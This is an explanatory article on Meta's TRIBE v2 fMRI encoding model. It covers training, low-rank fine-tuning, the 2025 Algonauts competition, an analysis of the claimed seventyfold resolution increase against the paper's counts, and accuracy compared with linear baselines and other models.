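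The "average person" is an average over a small group of people who contributed unequal amounts of data. Four people supplied 269 of the 452 training hours, and only they watched films with dialogue. The file list on GitHub mentions a tool for weighting participants, which may reduce the imbalance in hours. But weighting doesn't add viewers, so predictions for a film with dialogue must still depend mainly on what the model learned from those four.

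Most users can run the model only in unseen-subject mode. Brain Encoding Response Generator always uses this mode. The released weights don't include the slices for individual participants, so nobody can use them to predict how a particular training participant would respond.

### How training works

d'Ascoli and colleagues train all parts after the frozen networks together, by minimising the mean squared error between predicted and measured signals. They add no penalty on large weights of the kind that ridge regression uses. The recipe is otherwise conventional:

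| Setting | Value in the paper |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight |
| Batch size | 16 windows per update |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.0001 over the first 10% of updates, then falls along a cosine curve |
| Length | At most 15 epochs (passes through the data) |
| Early stopping | After three epochs without a better correlation on validation data |
| Hardware | One V100 graphics processor with 32 gigabytes, for less than a day |

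The validation data are films, stories or clips that are not in the training data. For datasets without a predefined split, the researchers set aside a random 10%. If they hold out 10% of every dataset, the 452 hours of scans leave about 14,600 windows for training, or roughly 900 updates per epoch and 13,700 over 15 epochs.

Meta's configuration file differs slightly from the paper. It sets the batch size to 8 and has no early-stopping rule. It also specifies Adam as the optimiser, but Adam and AdamW are identical when weight decay is zero, as it is in this file.

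The choice of squared error has a consequence for anyone who interprets the size of a prediction. The measured signal at each vertex has a standard deviation of 1. If the prediction has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and correlates with the measurement at $r$, and both have a mean of zero, the error is

$$\text{MSE} = 1 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma$$

This is smallest when $\sigma = r$. At a vertex where the model can reach a correlation of only 0.3, its best predictions vary 30% as much as the real response. Small predicted values may therefore mean that the model predicts the vertex poorly, even if the brain responds strongly there.

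*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* measures how strongly a video drives the cortex by taking the root mean square of the predictions over all vertices. This measure in effect gives more weight to regions that the model predicts well, although the paper describes it as making no assumption about which regions matter.

### Fine-tuning for new people

Researchers can train the model further on a particular person's scans to predict that person's responses. d'Ascoli and colleagues use half of each new participant's data, up to one hour, and train for one epoch with the same settings as before. They fine-tune the model on all the participants in a dataset together. Fine-tuning can change all of TRIBE v2's own weights, including the transformer's, but the three pretrained networks stay frozen.

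Each new participant needs a slice of the subject block. Copying the unseen-subject layer into each slice would take too much memory for a large dataset, although it would let the model start from the average response and learn how each person differs from it. Narratives, a collection of scans from 321 people listening to stories, would need 321 × 23.6 million, or about 7.6 billion, weights. Training with AdamW requires four numbers per weight (the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages). At four bytes each, these numbers would take up about 121 gigabytes, nearly four times the memory of the V100 on which the model was trained.

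d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore approximate the unseen-subject layer $L_{avg}$ by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$\underset{1152 \times 20484}{L_{avg}} \;\approx\; \underset{1152 \times 128}{A}\;\; \underset{128 \times 20484}{B}$$

TRIBE v2 finds $A$ and $B$ by singular value decomposition, a standard method that gives the closest possible approximation for a chosen inner size, here 128. All participants share $A$, which condenses the transformer's 1,152 curves to 128. Each participant has a separate copy of $B$, which determines how those 128 curves combine at each vertex.

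A copy of $B$ has 128 × 20,484 weights, or about 2.6 million, which is a ninth of the full slice. For Narratives, the total number of weights falls from 7.6 billion to about 840 million, and the memory needed to train them falls from 121 to about 13 gigabytes.

The paper presents the factorisation as a way to save memory, but it probably also reduces overfitting. Narratives participants have 27 minutes of scans on average, and half of that provides about 820 measurements per vertex. A full slice would have 1,152 adjustable weights per vertex, more than the measurements available, whereas the factorised version has 128. However, the factorised version may lose some individual detail at the start, because its 128 curves are those that matter most for the average response. If a person's brain follows a pattern that is weak in the average, fine-tuning has to recover it from about eight windows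 of data.

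## How does it differ from the 2025 model, and is its resolution seventy times higher?

TRIBE v2 keeps most of the design of TRIBE v1. Both models resample the embeddings from three frozen networks to two per second and pass them through a transformer with eight layers and eight attention heads. The new model predicts many more brain locations, is trained on data from more people, and can make predictions for people it has no data on. Meta's claim of a seventyfold gain in resolution probably refers to the number of locations, but the counts in the paper show only a 20- to 29-fold increase.

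### TRIBE v1 and the Algonauts 2025 competition

Every team in Algonauts 2025 received recordings of the same four people, who had watched about 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends*, three feature films and a nature documentary. The scanner took an image every 1.49 seconds, and the organisers had already averaged the voxels into 1,000 parcels. Teams first predicted the responses to a new season of *Friends*. The ranking then depended on their predictions for six films that differed from the training material.

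On the new season of *Friends*, TRIBE v1 scored 0.3195. Its average over the six films was 0.2146, with a wide spread:

| Film | Score |
|---|---|
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2604 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.2449 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.1924 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.1886 |
| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.1686 |

The Chaplin film has no spoken dialogue, so the model had to rely mostly on the picture. Scotti and Tripathy suggest that modality dropout was especially useful there.

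TRIBE v1 placed first among 263 teams, and the runner-up scored 0.2096. d'Ascoli and colleagues call its lead substantial because it is larger than the gap between second and fifth place. The lead is small compared with the differences between the four fMRI participants, for whom TRIBE v1's scores ranged from 0.172 to 0.238. TRIBE v1 beat the runner-up on every participant, but on one the difference was only 0.0002, and the third-placed team beat them both. Scotti and Tripathy also report that better model averaging gave the runner-up 0.2125 and their own team 0.2117, but these results came too late to count.

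TRIBE v1's winning entry was itself an average of 1,000 models. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained them with different random starting points and settings, then weighted them separately for each parcel. Model $i$ received the weight

$$w_{i} = \frac{\exp(\rho_{i}/0.3)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\rho_{j}/0.3)}$$

where $\rho_i$ is its score for that parcel on validation data. With only two models, scoring 0.30 and 0.24, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45. Even a clearly better model therefore gained little extra influence, and the result was probably close to a plain average.

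Removing the transformer from TRIBE v1 lowered its score from 0.31 to 0.23, but training a separate model for each person lowered it only to 0.29. Sharing one model between four people who had watched the same films therefore added little accuracy. The score also rose with the amount of training data. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw no plateau, whereas Scotti and Tripathy thought the curve was flattening.

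Averaged over all parcels, TRIBE v1 scored 0.54 relative to the noise ceiling (about 29% of the explainable variance), but it came close to the estimated ceiling in the regions that process sound and language. The ceiling was estimated from two films that each participant watched twice, *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, so using it for the other recordings assumes that they were about as noisy.

### What the other top teams did

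All the leading teams took their features from pretrained networks for vision, sound and language, and all of them averaged several models. They differed in what they put between the features and the brain, as Scotti and Tripathy describe:

| Place | Team | Score | Trained part of the model | Models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRIBE (Meta) | 0.2146 | One transformer | 1,000 |
| 2 | NCG (Max Planck) | 0.2096 | One transformer to combine the inputs, another to handle time | 20 |
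| 3 | SDA (Max Planck) | 0.2094 | Recurrent networks | 100 |
| 4 | MedARC | 0.2085 | Convolutions and linear layers | About 20 |
| 5 | CVIU-UARK | 0.2055 | No report | No report |
| 6 | University of Chicago | 0.1987 | Transformer that also used the preceding brain states | Not stated |

The NCG team tried building the known shape of the blood response into its model, once as a fixed curve and once as a learned filter. Both versions predicted worse than a transformer that learned the delay in the response during training. Letting the model use later moments of the film improved predictions slightly.

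SDA trained its model on the early sensory regions first, then gradually moved to regions that combine information. The model's best parcel reached 0.63, the highest of any team. MedARC and NCG both included networks that process several modalities at once, such as Qwen2.5-Omni. TRIBE v1 won without any, so they gave no decisive advantage.

### The competition score belongs to TRIBE v1

d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the win to "an earlier iteration" of the model in the text of their 2026 paper, but to TRIBE v2 in the caption of their results table. The table's scores for all four participants are identical to TRIBE v1's, and the competition ended in July 2025, eight months before Meta released TRIBE v2. Brain Encoding Response Generator also credits the earlier model.

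The 2026 paper does not report TRIBE v2's score on the six competition films, so it is unknown whether the new model would have won. A fair comparison would need to test a single TRIBE v2 model against a single TRIBE v1 model, because averaging 1,000 models raises a score regardless of their design.

### What changed in TRIBE v2

| | TRIBE v1 | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 cortical parcels | 20,484 cortical vertices, or 8,802 voxels in deeper regions |
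| Participants in training | 4 | 25 |
| Training material | Series and films with sound | The same, plus silent video, short clips without speech, and podcasts |
| People outside the training data | Not tested | Unseen-subject mode, tested on 695 people |
| Controlled experiments | Not tested | Tested with images, sounds and sentences |
| Numbers per modality | 1,024 | 384 |
| Width of the fused embedding | 3,072 | 1,152 |
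| Interval between predictions | 1.49 seconds | 1 second |
| Slow drift in the recordings | Left in | Removed |

The additions that matter most to users are the unseen-subject mode and the broader training material. TRIBE v1 could predict responses only for four particular people, so it gave researchers no prediction of how viewers in general would respond to a new film.

d'Ascoli and colleagues do not explain why they narrowed the fused embedding from 3,072 numbers to 1,152, but memory is a likely reason. At the old width, a single participant's slice of the subject block would need 3,072 × 20,484, or about 63 million, weights. The 26 slices and the wider transformer would together have about 2.5 billion, and training them with AdamW would take roughly 41 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes of the processor that the researchers used. At the new width, the same parts need about 12 gigabytes.

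Removing slow drift makes the two models' scores harder to compare. Drift may have raised TRIBE v1's scores a little, although it was most noticeable in two datasets that TRIBE v1 never used. Drift probably did not decide the competition, since all teams used the same recordings.

### Where the seventyfold figure comes from

The claim comes from Meta's announcement of 26 March 2026, which included the phrase "a 70x resolution increase as compared to similar models". In it, Meta did not name those models, give a number of outputs or define resolution.

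News outlets interpreted the figure differently. heise online reported it as a comparison with TRIBE v1. Neuroscience News' *Meta's TRIBE AI* described it as a gain in "spatial resolution" over the best earlier decoding models, although TRIBE v2 is an encoding model. The article added that researchers could now distinguish responses to a whispered word from responses to a loud bang. That has little to do with resolution, because such different sounds could produce different responses even on a coarse map.

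The Decoder's article *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* says that TRIBE v1 predicted 1,000 voxels and TRIBE v2 predicts 70,000, which would explain the seventyfold increase that Meta advertised. However, the 1,000 locations were parcels, not voxels, and the article gives no source for the 70,000.

In the paper of 7 May, TRIBE v2 predicts responses at 20,484 cortical vertices, about 20 times TRIBE v1's 1,000 parcels, which does not support the claim of seventy times. Adding the 8,802 voxels in deeper regions gives 29,286 outputs, or 29 times as many. But TRIBE v1 did not predict the deeper regions, so those voxels extend the model's coverage without making its map of the cortex finer. Meta's instructions for the released model also list an output of about 20,000 vertices.

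Neither the announcement nor the May paper explains the difference between 20 and 70, and the abstract that d'Ascoli and colleagues published on Meta's website in March mentions only "high-resolution" responses. The figure of 70,000 may describe an earlier version of the model that predicted voxels throughout the brain, but this is a guess. For the downloadable model, the supported ratio is 20.

### What the number of outputs measures

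The ratio of the models' output counts measures how densely they sample the brain, not how fine a detail they can predict. Because the points lie on a surface, the distance between them shrinks only with the square root of their number. Twenty times as many points on the same area are √20, or about 4.5, times as close together, and a true seventyfold increase would make them about 8.4 times as close.

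The human cortex covers very roughly 200,000 square millimetres, so a TRIBE v1 parcel covers about 200 square millimetres on average, the area of a square 14 millimetres wide. A TRIBE v2 vertex covers about 10 square millimetres, and neighbouring vertices are three to four millimetres apart.

The measurements at neighbouring vertices are less separate than this spacing suggests, because d'Ascoli and colleagues sample the scan within 3 millimetres of each vertex. Each sample covers a ball 6 millimetres across, which is wider than the distance to the next vertex. Two balls whose centres are 4 millimetres apart share about 15% of their volume, and at 3.4 millimetres they share about 24%. The cortex is only about 2.5 millimetres thick, so a ball centred halfway through it also extends into the tissue below and sometimes across a fold into a different stretch of cortex.

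The researchers align each person's scan with a template brain as a volume, without tracing that person's own cortex, and then place these balls on the template's surface. Where someone's folds differ from the template's, a ball may miss part of the cortex it should sample. This imperfect alignment and the overlap between balls both limit the spatial detail in the training data.

Predicting an average person's responses removes more detail. Suppose a face-selective area is 12 millimetres wide in two people but lies 6 millimetres further forward in one of them. Averaging their responses produces an area 18 millimetres wide, with full strength only in the middle 6 millimetres, which matches neither person's brain. The subject block's slices for individual subjects avoid this problem, but Meta did not release them.

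Every predicted map is also a fixed starting map plus a weighted mixture of 1,152 others, one for each number that enters the subject block, so the values at the 20,484 vertices can vary in at most 1,152 independent ways. TRIBE v1 used 3,072 numbers to predict 1,000 parcels, so its last layer allowed every parcel to vary independently. The maximum number of independent ways therefore rose 15%, from 1,000 to 1,152. For a model fine-tuned on new people, the maximum is 128 for each person.

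This limit affects how varied the predicted patterns can be more than how sharp they are, since each of the 1,152 maps can contain detail down to a single vertex. It may not reduce accuracy much, because neighbouring parts of the brain tend to respond together and real activity probably has far fewer independent patterns than there are vertices. How many independent patterns the trained model uses is still unknown. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) generates stimuli to maximise the predicted response of seven regions, but leaves counting the distinct response types across the cortex to future work.

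TRIBE v2 also averages away information about position in the picture before the transformer, and a dense grid cannot restore it. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) therefore starts from the hypothesis that the model will produce no map of the visual field, even though it has enough vertices to represent one.

d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report whether the model correctly predicts differences between neighbouring vertices, which would be one way to test how sharp its predictions are. When they compare predicted and measured contrast maps numerically, they first average the vertices into 360 parcels, which is coarser than TRIBE v1's output. Good agreement at that scale shows that the model finds the right regions, but provides little evidence about detail within them.

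### Resolution in time

TRIBE v2 makes a prediction every second, against every 1.49 seconds for TRIBE v1, but the underlying recordings are no faster. More than half of the training hours come from the same four people and the same scans as before. (Meta's announcement calls TRIBE v1's recordings "low-resolution", but it was the averaging into parcels that made them so.)

To give every dataset one value per second, the researchers interpolate linearly between successive scans. If scans took place at 1.49 and 2.98 seconds, the value at 2 seconds is 66% of the first scan's value plus 34% of the next scan's. This adds no new measurements, and the slow blood response limits both models equally.

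### Why parcel scores and vertex scores are not comparable

TRIBE v1's encoding scores describe parcels, whereas TRIBE v2 predicts vertices. Averaging changes the noise in the measured signal, so the same quality of prediction can produce very different scores. Suppose that all $n$ vertices in a parcel carry the same signal, with a variance of 1, and that each has its own independent noise, with a variance of $\sigma^2$. A model that predicts the signal perfectly then reaches these correlations:

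$$r_{\text{vertex}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}, \qquad r_{\text{parcel}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

With 20 vertices and a noise variance of 9, the score is 0.32 for a single vertex and 0.83 for the parcel average, although the model and its prediction are the same. Breathing and head movements affect neighbouring vertices together, so real noise is partly shared and averaging raises the score by less than this.

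Averaging can also hide a response. If half of a parcel becomes more active during a scene and the other half less active, the average may hardly change. A vertex model can represent the two halves separately, which is the real advantage of the finer output.

A lower score for TRIBE v2 would therefore not show that it is the worse model. A fair comparison would average its predicted vertices within TRIBE v1's parcels and score both models on the same films, with the same treatment of drift. The 2026 paper does not include this comparison, and its description of the scoring is also somewhat confusing. d'Ascoli and colleagues closely follow the 2025 paper's wording and define the encoding score as an average over "subjects and parcels", even though the new model's outputs are vertices.

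### Fine grids before TRIBE

The organisers of Algonauts 2025 chose the 1,000 parcels, so every team worked at that resolution. Outside the competition, researchers had long fitted encoding models to individual voxels. In 2016, for example, Alexander Huth and colleagues had people listen to stories and mapped, voxel by voxel, how their brains responded to the meaning of the words. A typical dataset at 3 tesla contains about 100,000 voxels, almost five times as many locations as TRIBE v2 predicts on the cortex.

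d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge this tradition when they call a linear voxelwise method the "current gold standard" and adapt it as their baseline. Those models usually covered one person at a time, which also spared them the blurring that comes from averaging people.

Using a single model to predict responses for many people is rarer at this level of detail, but TRIBE v2 was not the first to do it. The image encoder in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*, which d'Ascoli and colleagues describe as the work closest to their own, already did so for individual voxels. It covered only the visual cortex, whereas TRIBE v2 also predicts responses to speech and sound across the rest of the cortex.

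## How accurate are its predictions, including for people it was not trained on?

TRIBE v2 predicts responses to unfamiliar films and stories above chance across most of the cortex, and more accurately than a linear model given the same embeddings. For a group of people it was not trained on, its prediction is closer to the group's average response than most members' own scans are. d'Ascoli and colleagues give no noise ceiling for TRIBE v2, so it is unclear how much predictable signal the model misses.

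### The eight datasets

The recordings come from eight existing fMRI datasets, four for training and four for testing:

| Dataset | Use | Stimuli | People | Hours of scans | Hours of distinct material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | A television series and films | 4 | 268.7 | 64.5 |
| LeBel 2023 | Training | Podcast stories | 8 | 85.8 | 16.1 |
| BOLD Moments | Training | Three-second video clips | 10 | 61.9 | 0.9 |
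| Wen 2017 | Training | Silent video clips | 3 | 35.2 | 3.1 |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | An audiobook | 112 | 180.2 | 4.8 |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | Testing | Film clips | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | Ten feature films | 86 | 160.6 | 19.4 |
| Narratives | Testing | Spoken stories | 321 | 146.6 | 4.4 |

(The 0.9 hours for BOLD Moments follow from its 1,102 clips. The paper lists 33 hours, apparently counting repeated showings.)

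The datasets contain 1,117.7 hours of scans from 720 people, but TRIBE v2 was trained on 451.6 hours from 25 of them. Scans from the other 695 were used for testing. Publicity and some research papers don't clearly separate training data from test data. Meta wrote that it used "a massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers", and The Decoder reported that the model was trained on all 720. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* gives the training data as more than 500 hours from more than 700 individuals, which matches neither the training set nor the total.

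d'Ascoli and colleagues had two reasons for this split. Earlier work suggested that many hours from a few people make better training data than a few hours from many. Testing, on the other hand, requires many people who saw or heard the same thing, because a small group gives a noisy average.

The TRIBE v2 paper describes the BOLD Moments clips, which were part of the training data, as videos with sound, but Zhao, Xu and colleagues, who used the same dataset in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, report that participants watched them without sound. If so, about 14% of TRIBE v2's training hours included soundtracks that the participants did not hear. This could have weakened what the model learned about responses to sound, although it would have learned the correct relation from the podcasts and films.

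### Making the recordings comparable

Each research group had cleaned and aligned its recordings in its own way. d'Ascoli and colleagues would have preferred to run one standard program on all the raw data, but missing information and inconsistent file formats prevented this. They themselves processed only the podcast recordings. The other seven datasets were already aligned to one of three template brains, so the team located the standard cortical mesh in each template and sampled the signal there.

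They then rescaled the signal at each vertex to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each session, which removes differences in the scanners' units but not in the original cleaning. Testing on new people therefore also means testing on data that was processed somewhat differently. For example, the feature-film dataset uses a template that none of the training datasets use.

The last major step was to remove slow drifts, which can arise as the scanner warms up or a person's head settles. If the signal at a vertex tends to fall over a recording, a model that can infer how far the recording has progressed can predict this fall without predicting any response to the story. A nine-second excerpt gives little indication of its position in the recording, but a 100-second window may include the opening titles, and text embeddings near the start incorporate less earlier dialogue.

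Even a small drift can raise the score a lot. If a slow trend accounts for 4% of the variance at a vertex, a prediction containing only that trend correlates with the signal at √0.04 = 0.2, nearly as high as TRIBE v1's winning score in the Algonauts competition. Drift would also have favoured the transformer over a linear model with a short window, so removing it makes the comparison fairer.

### Accuracy on new films and stories

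d'Ascoli and colleagues first tested the model on the 25 participants it was trained on. They held back some films, stories or clips from training and correlated the model's predictions for them with the fMRI recordings.

The best-predicted regions depended on the stimulus. For podcasts, scores peaked in the temporal cortex, which processes sound and language. They peaked in the visual cortex for silent videos and short clips. Films with dialogue produced both peaks, and predictions were significantly above chance across most of the cortex. In deeper regions, scores were two to three times lower and varied less by location, but most were still significant.

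One of the eight "deeper regions" is the lateral ventricles, fluid-filled cavities that contain no neurons. The researchers nevertheless describe a combined text and audio response in parts of them. Any predictable signal there presumably comes from neighbouring tissue, or from breathing and blood flow that change with the story. The same influences could contribute to the low scores in other deep regions.

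"Above chance" is also a modest standard with this much data. To get independent samples, d'Ascoli and colleagues kept one scan per minute. They then compared the correlation with what random noise would produce. Five hours of held-out recordings give 300 samples. With that many, a correlation of about 0.11 would be significant at the usual 5% level, before correcting for testing thousands of vertices, but would explain little more than 1% of the variance.

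The scores may be slightly too high, because the same held-back data also determined when training stopped. They are also weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of material, since a new episode of *Friends* has the same actors and sets as the old ones. TRIBE v1 scored about a third lower on the six competition films than on a new season of *Friends*.

### The linear baseline

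To find out how much the transformer contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues built a linear model, "Deep FIR", for comparison. FIR stands for finite impulse response, another name for a conventional encoding model with delayed features. Deep FIR receives the same embeddings as TRIBE v2 but replaces the transformer with a linear filter that covers nine time points. Because it learned more slowly, they trained it for 30 passes through the data instead of 15.

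TRIBE v2 scored significantly higher than the linear filter on all the training datasets. According to the paper, using the same embeddings ensures that the gap "reflects the architectural advantage of our transformer-based integration". The shared embeddings rule out better features as the explanation, but the transformer is both nonlinear and has a longer window than the filter. Testing a linear filter with a 100-second window, or a transformer with a nine-second window, would help separate the effects of these two differences, but the paper reports neither test.

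The baseline may also be weaker than a well-tuned ridge regression, because d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it "in the same conditions" as TRIBE v2, without a penalty on large weights. Stopping training early has a similar effect to this penalty, but it does not let researchers tune the penalty for the data. Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of ridge models depended noticeably on the size of the penalty.

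### When complexity helps

Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on three datasets. They trained the models on some participants and tested how well they predicted the responses of others in 1,000 brain parcels. All the models used embeddings from the same three frozen networks as TRIBE v2. Zhao and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 from scratch on each dataset, so the results apply to its architecture, not to the weights Meta released.

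Three of the models predicted from the stimulus alone: a ridge regression, TRIBE v2 and MIRAGE (another large transformer model from 2026). MIRAGE and the ridge regression differed by only about 1% on the HCP films, but MIRAGE was clearly better on the other two datasets. The benefit of a nonlinear model therefore varies greatly with the data.

Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the models reproduced the way in which activity in different parcels rises and falls together. For each model, this score compares the correlations between all pairs of parcels in the predictions with those in the recordings:

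| | HCP films | BOLD Moments | Algonauts 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 154 | 10 | 4 |
| Test material also used in training | 100% | 100% | 89.7% |
| Ridge regression, 11 million weights | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| TRIBE v2, 143 to 357 million weights | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| MIRAGE, 1,098 million weights | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Ridge regression with recent scans | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

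On this measure, TRIBE v2 beat the simple regression only on the Algonauts data, which include many hours of scans per person. It did far worse on BOLD Moments, which has about five minutes of distinct video in the version used here. This suggests that the architecture needs a lot of varied material, which Meta's training set provides.

The study does not settle how much the nonlinearity itself contributes to accuracy. Its ridge regression used a single moment of the film, from three scans earlier, so it had even less context than Deep FIR. Almost all the test material was also in the training data, paired with other viewers' responses. A large model could therefore do well by memorising the average response to each scene, which would not help it with a new film.

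The last row of the table is a linear model that also received the person's previous eight scans. When it received new scans at least every four time steps, it predicted the signal better than all three stimulus-only models on every dataset. It also generally beat the nonlinear models that had the same information. Some of the fMRI signal therefore depends on what the person's brain was already doing, which TRIBE v2 has no access to. But a model that needs previous scans cannot be used to predict the response of someone who is not in a scanner.

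### More training data

TRIBE v2's score on the Courtois NeuroMod recordings rises log-linearly with the hours of training data per person, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw no plateau. The four participants have about 67 hours of scans each, so another doubling would take a total of roughly 134 hours per person.

The researchers conclude that TRIBE v2 is "uniquely positioned" to benefit as public collections of brain scans grow. The curve doesn't support "uniquely", because it covers only TRIBE v2, and a linear model might improve at the same rate. The curve also shows only the effect of adding more hours from the same four people watching similar material, whereas new public datasets mostly add new people, scanners and tasks.

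Combining datasets does not always help. When Moussa and Toneva added 63 hours of podcast recordings to the 234 hours of *Friends* used to train their model, RABBiT, its correlation on unseen stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. Too little training did not explain the drop. The podcast recordings came from the same collection that TRIBE v2 uses. RABBiT is smaller and takes only audio as input, so TRIBE v2 may handle mixed data better. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report how TRIBE v2 performs when one of its four training datasets is left out.

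### Predicting the average of a new group

For new people, d'Ascoli and colleagues run TRIBE v2 in unseen-subject mode, in which it makes the same prediction for everyone. They average the recordings of all the people who saw or heard the same material and compare the prediction with this average. The group correlation is

$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \mathrm{corr}_t\big(\hat{y}_v(t),\; \bar{y}_v(t)\big)$$

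where $\hat{y}_v$ is the prediction at vertex $v$, $\bar{y}_v$ is the average recording there, and $V$ is the number of vertices.

As a reference, the researchers correlate each person's scan with the average of everyone else's. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) distinguishes this leave-one-out correlation from one that includes the person in the average. Including the person inflates the correlation in small groups. With nine people, about the number who watched each film in the feature-film dataset, each scan would correlate at 1/√9, or 0.33, with an average that included it, even if the scans were pure noise.

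In all four test datasets, TRIBE v2's prediction correlated better with the group average than most individual scans did. Its best result was on the HCP data, where its group correlation was close to 0.4, twice that of the median participant. These recordings are the cleanest of the four because they come from a stronger scanner (7 tesla instead of 3) and include the most repetitions. However, the result is based on only one hour of distinct film.

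Moussa and Toneva ran the released weights on several Narratives stories and obtained group correlations within the range Meta reported, which independently confirms the basic result for speech. In *RABBiT*, their own model predicted language regions better than TRIBE v2, by about 0.10 on one story and 0.12 on one section of *Le Petit Prince*, even though it has only 12.9 million trainable weights. Its advantage was largest in auditory and temporal regions. The two models were about equal in frontal language areas, and TRIBE v2 did better in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain.

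The comparison may be slightly unfair to TRIBE v2, which received the stories in chunks of about 62 seconds but had trained on 100-second windows. Timing errors probably don't explain the gap, since it remained at least 0.095 in both examples when the alignment was shifted by one scan in either direction. A small specialised model can therefore do better than a large general one on spoken stories.

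### Why a prediction can beat a scan

A prediction can match the group better than a real scan because the scan is noisy. Suppose that each person's recording at a vertex is the sum of a signal that everyone shares, with a variance of 1, and independent noise with a variance of $\sigma^2$. In a group of $N$ people, one person's scan and the average of the others correlate at

$$r_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)\,\big(1+\sigma^2/(N-1)\big)}}$$

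If a prediction correlates with the shared signal at $\rho$, its correlation with the group average is

$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/N}}$$

Averaging scans from a large group removes nearly all the noise that remains in a single scan. The prediction therefore correlates with the group average better than a single scan does whenever $\rho$, its correlation with the shared signal, exceeds $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. With a noise variance of 21, any $\rho$ above about 0.21 is enough. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to repeated scans. If two recordings of the same response correlate at 0.04, a perfect prediction correlates with either of them at √0.04, or 0.2.

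The result is useful for studying how people in general respond to a film, but it does not mean that the model can replace a scan for learning about a particular person. Each recording may also contain a personal response, which appears every time that person watches the film but differs from other people's. This response counts as noise in the group correlation, although it may be what a doctor or psychologist wants to measure.

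If the shared signal and the personal response each have a variance of 1 and the remaining noise has a variance of 4, a single scan correlates with the personal response at 1/√6, or 0.41. A perfect prediction of the shared signal has a correlation of 0 with the personal response. Averaging four scans of the person raises the scan's correlation to 0.58, but averaging four runs of TRIBE v2 changes nothing because the output is the same each time. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) encountered this limit when comparing the model with a study of 20 people. The human results were expressed relative to the variation between participants, which a single deterministic prediction doesn't have.

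### How close is it to the ceiling?

D'Ascoli and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling from repeated viewings for TRIBE v1, but not for TRIBE v2. The leave-one-out correlation between one person and the group can't replace that ceiling, because a model can exceed it. In *RABBiT*, predictions for the primary auditory cortex reached a group correlation of about 0.55, while the leave-one-out correlation was 0.27.

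The two HCP numbers, 0.4 for the model and about 0.2 for the median person, allow a rough estimate. It depends heavily on how much of the cortex responds to the films in the same way in everyone. The table applies the formulas above to a group of 176 people, first with a shared signal of equal strength at every vertex, then with a shared signal at only half of them:

| Correlation with the group average | Shared signal everywhere | Shared signal in half of the cortex |
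|---|---|---|
| Median person | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TRIBE v2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of 20 people | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Perfect prediction | 0.95 | 0.49 |

TRIBE v2 reaches about 42% of the ceiling in the first case and about 81% in the second. The true figure could lie outside this range, since both cases greatly simplify the brain. Publishing each vertex's correlation and ceiling would make it possible to calculate it.

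Under the first assumption, the model predicts the group response about as well as the average of five people's scans does, and under the second, about as well as the average of ten. Under either assumption, an experiment with 20 participants would measure the group response more accurately than TRIBE v2 predicts it. Researchers seldom estimate a group response from one person, so the comparison with a single scan is less impressive than it sounds.

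Zhao and colleagues' regional results also suggest that where prediction works depends largely on how consistently people respond. The more similarly a parcel responded across the training participants, the better the stimulus-only ridge regression predicted it in new people. The rank correlation between this similarity and prediction accuracy was 0.99 on the HCP films, 0.87 on BOLD Moments and 0.96 on the Algonauts data. A low score in a frontal region may therefore reflect differences between viewers more than a fault in the model.

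### Fine-tuning on a new person

TRIBE v2 can also adapt to individuals. d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned it on half of each new participant's recordings and tested it on the rest. The fine-tuning half averaged 14 minutes per participant in Narratives, 30 in the HCP data, 48 in *Le Petit Prince* and 56 in the feature-film dataset.

Fine-tuning significantly raised the scores in all four datasets. The fine-tuned model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. This is a practical advantage for anyone who has only a short scan. But the linear model is a weak baseline here, because it has to learn the whole relation between stimulus and brain from a few minutes of data, while TRIBE v2 has already been trained on 452 hours.

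*RABBiT* shows how much the length of the scan matters. Moussa and Toneva fitted ridge regressions to 19 people who listened to a 56-minute story, and compared them with their own pretrained model before and after a brief adaptation to each person. The table gives the change in score relative to the pretrained model without adaptation, averaged over auditory and language regions:

| Minutes of scans from the person | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
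|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge on the speech network's last layer | −30% | −9% | +6% | +19% | +26% |
| Ridge on its eighth layer | −9% | +4% | +30% | +43% | +47% |
| Pretrained model, adapted to the person | +21% | +31% | +48% | +52% | +56% |

With five minutes of data, the linear models did worse than a prediction that ignored the individual. With 40 minutes, the better linear model came close to the adapted model. Choosing a different layer of the speech network changed the linear result by 13 to 24 percentage points. These results come from a different pretrained model, but they suggest that TRIBE v2's advantage over a linear model would shrink with longer scans and better-chosen features.

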